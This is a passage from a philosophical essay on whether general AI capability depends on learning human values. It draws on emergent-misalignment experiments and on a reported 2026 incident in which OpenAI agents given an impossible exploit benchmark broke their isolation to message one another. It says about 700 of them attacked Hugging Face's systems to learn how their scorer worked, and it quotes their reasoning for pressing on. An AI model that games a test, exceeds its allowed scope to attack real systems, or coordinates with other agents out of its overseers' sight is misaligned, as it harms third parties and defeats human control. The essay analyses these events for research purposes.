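But the experiments connect one value to another, and provide little sign that losing its ethics would seriously impair a system's intelligence, as Railton suggests it might. In a follow-up study, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers to general questions were misaligned, but more than 99% were coherent. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless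 examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's former behaviour, which would be surprising if the first round of training had destroyed abilities that take a long time to learn.

A model that still answers questions sensibly after its values were changed might have lost some subtler skill, such as keeping other people's trust over a long project. These experiments also changed models that had already learned a great deal, whereas Railton's argument is mostly about development. A person who became callous at forty would keep most of what he had learned as a child, but that wouldn't show that a callous child would have learned as much. So the experiments show that ability can survive a change of values, but they don't show that it could have developed without the original ones.

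### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about flexible pursuit comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task. Some of them looked for ways to cheat, and hundreds broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

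Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research went to OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

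The investigators looked for motives and described them as we would describe a person's. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work. The agents already had a way to produce answers that would look correct, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers and fail them for cheating. METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, which would mean that hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to learn about a safeguard that didn't exist.

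METR had other AI agents sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
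| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The third and fourth rows are what we would expect from instrumental convergence. Most of these agents sought general means that might help with their goal, and many often had no clear idea how they would help. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents did this much more than earlier systems that cheated on tests.

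The numbers are less precise than they look. METR says it had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. It relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of the model lying to it, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The experiments on blackmail also suggest that an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour.

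Even so, it is very hard to describe what happened without attributing a shared goal to the agents. They divided the work, announced deadlines and let one another veto risky steps. Some weighed the good of the group against their own results. One agent dropped an experiment that would have informed the others because it estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and expected the result to help in fewer than 5% of cases. Another, with little chance of passing, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

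Patel distinguished two kinds of inclination that training might produce, which correspond closely to the drive to act and the drive towards an outcome. The first is like a smoker's wish to go out for a cigarette. The agents' eagerness to use shared message boards may have been of this kind, since they had used such boards during training. The second is an aim that an agent can plan for. Cotra argued that training couldn't have directly rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. They must have been using a general ability to plan in a situation that was new to them.

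They also kept trying even though the test wasn't part of their training and so offered no reward. So these agents can't simply have been collecting reward, as the boat program did. They had learned an aim in training and carried it into new circumstances, something like getting a passing score by whatever means worked. Cotra thinks their continued effort is unsurprising, because a company would reject a model that made an effort only during training.

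Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, which suggests that they had some evaluative grasp. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another objected to a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, because this would be manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But METR found that ethical doubts very seldom limited what the agents did. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

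This is a problem for the view that ethical understanding automatically guides a capable system's behaviour. The agents could detect and accurately describe an ethically relevant feature of their situation, but they usually carried on anyway. In their behaviour, at least, they resembled the unmoved professor in Dung's philosophical example. However, they would not manipulate a researcher by email even while breaking into a company's systems, so whatever moved them included some scruples, unevenly applied.

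Anthropic found something similar when it investigated incidents involving its own models. One recurring problem was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was acting on the real internet. The second problem suggests that pursuing a task single-mindedly can make a system less able to notice facts. But the facts Claude missed would have given it a reason to stop, and missing them didn't keep it from doing damage.

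The harm was done and the investigations began without anyone settling whether these systems had desires. OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that all companies should rethink how they secure AI agents. Asking about motives was still useful. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR wants future inquiries to ask what "motives" lay behind an agent's misbehaviour, and how training and deployment produced them. If the agents were trying to pass impossible tests, developers should stop setting such tests, but that would hardly help if the agents were trying to escape. We can use motives this way without knowing whether the agents saw anything good in passing the tests. Cotra said that the agents'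 drives were "in many ways alien" to ours, but that it would be silly not to speak of their motives and goals.

### Whether language models are clean cases

There is a serious objection to using any of this as evidence about mere drives. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people constantly praise, complain and explain what was worth doing and why. A model that can predict such writing has learned a great deal about what people see as good, so when it plans well, it may be relying on a grasp of value that it acquired from us. The Hugging Face agents would then be no evidence of what a machine with no view of the good could do.

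Cotra's account of the agents fits this objection. She says that training on human text gave them concepts such as sacrifice and the collective, and that later training on difficult tasks taught them to pursue goals creatively. They used human ideas to organise themselves. Without such ideas, each of the 1,200 agents might have kept working alone and failing its own test.

The objection is right that existing systems can't show that general planning is possible without learning what people value. The boat program had no way to learn what people value, but it had no general ability either. Language models have much more general ability, but they learned it from people who cared about things. We have no example of a system that has general ability without a way to learn what people value. Someone who thinks general planning depends on such learning can also claim some support from the fact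 that companies' most capable systems all begin with human writing.

But this is weaker than the claim that a system must see some good in its own end. Railton's con artist learns what people value without valuing it himself, and the Hugging Face agents used their understanding of cooperation to cheat more effectively. If a system can get what it needs for planning by learning about other people's values, an indifferent machine trained on our writing could get it too.

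The defender might reply that the models also value some of what they learned to describe, as the rare refusals suggest. Perhaps they keep going because they see good in solving a problem or helping a colleague. I don't think the records rule this out, and METR describes the agents as altruistic towards one another. But if this is true, the models have some genuine desires, and those desires helped them attack a company.

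A cleaner test would need a system that learned to plan across a wide range of situations without learning what anyone thought was good. Building one from human writing seems hard. Even if we deleted words like "good", "fair" and "ought", the rest of the text would still describe people who work hard for some things and avoid others, and a capable model could work out what they valued from that. We could instead train a program entirely in simulated worlds, with no human text, and keep widening the worlds to make its abilities more general. If it learned to plan as well as a language model, the objection would fail. If it did not, we would still have to find out whether it lacked a grasp of value or only the many ordinary facts that human writing also contains.
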